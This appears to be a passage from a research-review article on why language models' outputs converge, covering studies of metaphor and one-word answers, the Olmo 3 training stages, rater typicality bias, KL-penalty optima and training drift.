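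That paper compares its scores only with those of answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. About half of these pairs scored above 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

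Counting ideas gives clearer evidence of concentration. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so Schaeffer and colleagues want a matched set of human answers before anyone calls this a collapse.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name an example from each of 95 categories, such as trees, tools and fruits, and also to pick any word at all. Each model answered eight times, and Parikh counted exact matches instead of comparing vectors. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

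For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded the first answers of American students in about 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of students named an oak first. The clearest exception was countries, because two thirds of the students named their own. Students from one country are a narrow group, so a broader sample would probably make the models look even narrower by comparison.

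The pattern holds in other languages. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 253 pairs of models with a human baseline, and in 245 pairs the two models' answers were more alike than two people's. The other eight pairs all included a very small model whose non-English output was incoherent.

Asking models for originality helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The strongest rewording reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

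Narrowing also affects the opinions that models express. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, had four small models answer questions from three large social surveys. For three of the models, two draws from the same model gave the same answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two survey respondents did.

Varied wording can hide a loss of diversity in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. When the seven-billion-parameter reasoning version wrote stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, its answers had 78% less variety in meaning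 than the base model's.

### Which models used filtered fine-tuning

Documented cases of filtered fine-tuning include DeepSeek-R1, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 and, in a looser form, MintAct, all of which also involved reinforcement learning. Most companies publish too little about their commercial models for outsiders to know whether they used the method.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of filtered fine-tuning, and its answers in the census were not especially conventional. For each answer a model gives, Parikh takes −log₂ of the share of other models' answers that match it, then averages these values to score the model. A lower score means more conventional answers. R1 scored 1.92 bits, compared with averages of 1.59 for Chinese labs and 1.54 for the leading American ones. This doesn't rule out that filtered fine-tuning made R1's answers more conventional, because nobody knows what it would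 have scored without that training.

Two other DeepSeek models show how much the later stages of training can matter. V3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but v3.2 had further training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, and their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Much of the gap in scores came from v3.2 sampling more widely. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03.

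Some of the narrowness arises after training. Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. The effect of temperature also cannot be removed for every model, because 47 of the 105 services ignored the request to set it to zero.

Some models are also trained on other models' outputs. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers written by two models, one of which was DeepSeek-R1. If filtering had narrowed the range of R1's outputs, Olmo 3 could have inherited that narrowness even if its own developers filtered nothing.

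### Where in training the variety disappears

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared supervised training, best-of-n and reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the study found that reinforcement learning made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across texts, but made no meaningful difference on general instructions. The study is now dated, and it did not test filtered fine-tuning, because its best-of-n condition selected answers without training on them.

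Karouzos and colleagues made a more detailed comparison using the published stages of Olmo 3, drawing 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much variety in meaning remained after each stage, as a share of the base model's.

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
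| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

The supervised stage caused most of the loss of variety in Think, and DPO caused a large part of it in Instruct. Reinforcement learning on its own removed little variety, but the model also learned less from it. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems in a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think, so some of the variety they kept came from wrong answers.

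Instruct started from Think's supervised model, and further training on broader data raised its variety from 38% to 62%. Supervised training can therefore increase a narrow model's variety when the examples are varied enough.

Parikh also found supervised training to be the decisive stage for one-word answers. The 32-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 3.1 never picked "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After supervised training, it picked the word 14% of the time, more often than any other. DPO then reduced this to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

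### Raters who prefer typical text

Preference tuning could narrow a model because people like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and report finding it in preference datasets. Skobelev and colleagues describe the evidence as showing that raters tend to favor the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

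The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows what follows. Suppose the reward for an answer y includes a bonus of α ln p₀(y), where p₀ is the starting model. Two equally good answers then end with probabilities proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 + α/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If α is twice β, a starting ratio of 2:1 becomes 8:1. This is the reverse of Gai and colleagues' bonus for rare answers. More data would not help, because a reward model that captured the raters' taste perfectly would still contain the bias.

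To counter mode collapse, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. When asked for a joke about cars, the model had always given the same pun about a fork in the road, but with the new prompt it gave five different jokes.

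The remedy's success shows that the trained model can still produce other jokes, but it is only weak evidence of why one joke came to dominate. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the technique no better than asking for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, the technique's original prompt covered 78% of the possible answers, and the plain request covered 93%.

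Timing is a harder problem for the rater-bias explanation. Raters' preferences enter through DPO or reinforcement learning, but the Olmo reasoning model had already lost most of its variety by then. The bias could still have entered earlier, indirectly. Olmo's supervised examples came largely from models that had already been trained, including GPT-4, and the text those models wrote would reflect any preferences they had learned from raters.

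### Penalties with a narrow optimum

*KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse* (Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a second explanation. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, common rewards and penalty settings have a narrow optimum, whichever direction of the KL divergence the developer uses. If so, even a perfectly trained model would produce a narrow range of outputs.

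*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same kind of formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because the penalized optimum gives every answer some probability. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. If two jokes start out equally likely and earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.9, then with β at 0.02 the second is 148 times as likely as the first at the optimum. The first joke still has a positive probability, but a user who asks ten times will probably not see it.

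With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's proportions, so any strong preference in the base model survives.

The Olmo 3 results partly support this explanation. DPO fits a model to an optimum of this form, and it removed 23 points of Instruct's remaining variety. It removed only 4 points from Think, which had little variety left. The explanation does not apply to the reinforcement-learning stage, which had no KL penalty. It also cannot account for the losses from supervised training, which were the largest.

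### Demonstrations from too few sources

Karouzos and colleagues think the supervised data explain the difference between the two versions of Olmo. The Think version learned from two related teachers, and the Instruct version from a wider range of sources. A model that imitates two teachers well will be about as narrow as they are. The two versions also differed in their starting weights and the kinds of task they trained on, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

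Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the narrowing came from Think's reasoning format, since reasoning step by step might lead a model to the same answer each time. When they made Think answer without reasoning, accuracy fell by about 18 points on grade-school math and by more on harder problems, but variety did not recover, so the narrowing is in the weights.

Yet a model can develop favorite answers that its training examples do not contain. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors used the topics or images they planned to test. The trained model still had a clear favorite image for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language.

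They then added a single metaphor for each test topic. When that metaphor used the image the model already favored, the image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. An image that had ranked sixth reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not learn food comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, from one example, but five to seven copies were enough.

This suggests that supervised training mostly amplifies preferences the base model already has. Some of the narrowness may arise during pretraining. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that when three families of open models continued passages from their training data, their continuations were less varied than the original ones under every sampling method tried.

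It is unclear what creates these preferences in the base model, but simple word frequency does not explain them. Parikh calculates that if models had named the members of a category in proportion to how often the words appear in ordinary text, the favorite would have taken 12% of the answers on average instead of 63%.

### Too few examples

Skobelev and colleagues start from a different question: how accurately can a model learn a distribution from a limited number of examples? They measure the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If p is the target distribution and q the fitted model, then, averaged over repeated fits,

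C(q) = C(p) + variance + squared bias + alignment.

The variance is the scatter between fits, and the bias is the difference between the average fit and the target. Both terms make the model narrower. The alignment term, 2 Σ p(y)·bias(y), is positive when the fitted model gives too much weight to the target's most common answers and negative when it spreads its probability too widely.

The variance term is equivalent to genetic drift. For a model that exactly copies the proportions in n examples, it equals (1 − C(p))/n, which agrees with Shapiro's law for the loss of variety.

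The experiments support the wider claim that models' outputs can be either more or less alike than humans'. On programming problems, the four models' solutions were initially between 0.74 and 1.64 times as similar to one another as human solutions were, and training on more human solutions moved the models towards the human level from above and below. On the surveys, enough training data brought all four close to the human level, a ratio of 1.

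So supervised training does not inherently narrow a model. But these models were learning from people, whereas filtered fine-tuning trains a model on its own filtered output. More examples would only bring the model closer to that output, however narrow it may already be.

### Do separate runs disagree?

The explanations differ in what they predict for a developer who repeats the same training from the same starting model.

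| Cause | Repeated runs | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Settle on different answers | Agree only as often as their starting proportions imply |
| Raters' taste | Agree | Agree if the raters' tastes are similar |
| Narrow optimum | Agree | Agree if the base models and rewards are similar |
| Narrow demonstrations | Agree | Agree if the examples have common sources |
| Too few examples | Differ through the variance, agree in the bias | Depends on the data and the starting model |

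Models from different companies agree far more than drift alone would predict. In 14 categories, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. The top answer received 75% of the votes, compared with 34% among people. Drift leaves an answer's average share unchanged, so if every model had started with the human proportions and drifted separately to a single answer, about 34% of models would have settled on the top human answer.

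A base model is a better reference than human answers because models don't start with human proportions. Parikh took the six or so most popular answers in each category and measured how OLMo 3.1's base model divided its probability among them. The overall favorite averaged 44% across the 96 categories. Drift would have left that average about the same, but it rose to 58% after supervised training, which points to a systematic push toward the favorite.

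Much of the agreement existed before that push. Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models from different companies to complete metaphors as a helpful assistant would, 100 times per topic. The table shows the image each model used most often.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
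| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

All three models already agree on doubt and language and disagree on nostalgia before post-training, when no rater or reward filter has influenced them. A difference between two finished models therefore does not prove drift during fine-tuning.

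*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) examines how models make random choices, such as picking a digit. With 100 different lead-ins, a base model produced many different distributions. After supervised training, nearly all the lead-ins gave the same distribution, which closely matched one the base model had produced for a single lead-in. A distribution from OLMo 2's base model also matched that of Tulu 3, which descends from Llama. This match across families is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the best of 100 candidates after seeing Tulu's results.

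Similarity between companies' models doesn't rule out chance altogether. An early model might have come to favor an answer by drift, and later models might have learned it from text that model produced. "Serendipity" could be such a case. It appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples in OLMo's supervised data, but it is the word that a simulated random-word tool returns most often there. Parikh also found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. Drift in a common ancestor could explain this as well as a shared training recipe could.

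Repeated training runs would separate these possibilities, but they are expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers seldom do them. The largest comparison, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), covers 150 small models. It finds that refusal patterns correlate at 0.984 between post-training seeds, 0.811 between pretraining seeds and 0.779 between pretraining datasets.

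On that evidence, chance matters much more in pretraining than in post-training. However, a post-training seed in such a study changes only the order of a fixed set of examples, so it leaves out the fresh sampling that causes drift in filtered fine-tuning.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closer to testing drift, because some of its training paths include GRPO, which draws fresh samples. Each path was run with three seeds, so GRPO models trained on the same data could give different answers and earn different rewards. Agreement scores varied least between seeds after DPO. A direct test of drift would repeat one filtered fine-tuning recipe several times, drawing fresh samples each time.

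### When narrowing is wanted

Losing some of this variety doesn't hurt users, because it came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct ones. When they excluded wrong answers, less than 10% of the fall remained on one set of programming problems, 38% on another, 57% to 64% on math, and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. Even where good answers become more alike, people may prefer the result. In a comparison judged by another model, stories from both finished versions of Olmo beat the base model's more than 97% of the time.

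Developers also want a model to stop producing harmful answers, however varied those were, but further training can reverse this kind of narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that further training on other data made every model tested substantially more harmful. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same training, depending only on the random seed.

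On hard problems, the drawback of mode collapse is reduced exploration. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on grade-school math by 24 points, but raised Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on math and 7 for Think with its reasoning switched off. In that mode, Think's correct answers were half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

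Voting can also make results worse when a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, every Olmo model did worse with voting than with a single answer. Asking models from several companies would not necessarily help, since Jiang and colleagues warn that models with overlapping training may add little variety. In the census, models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.
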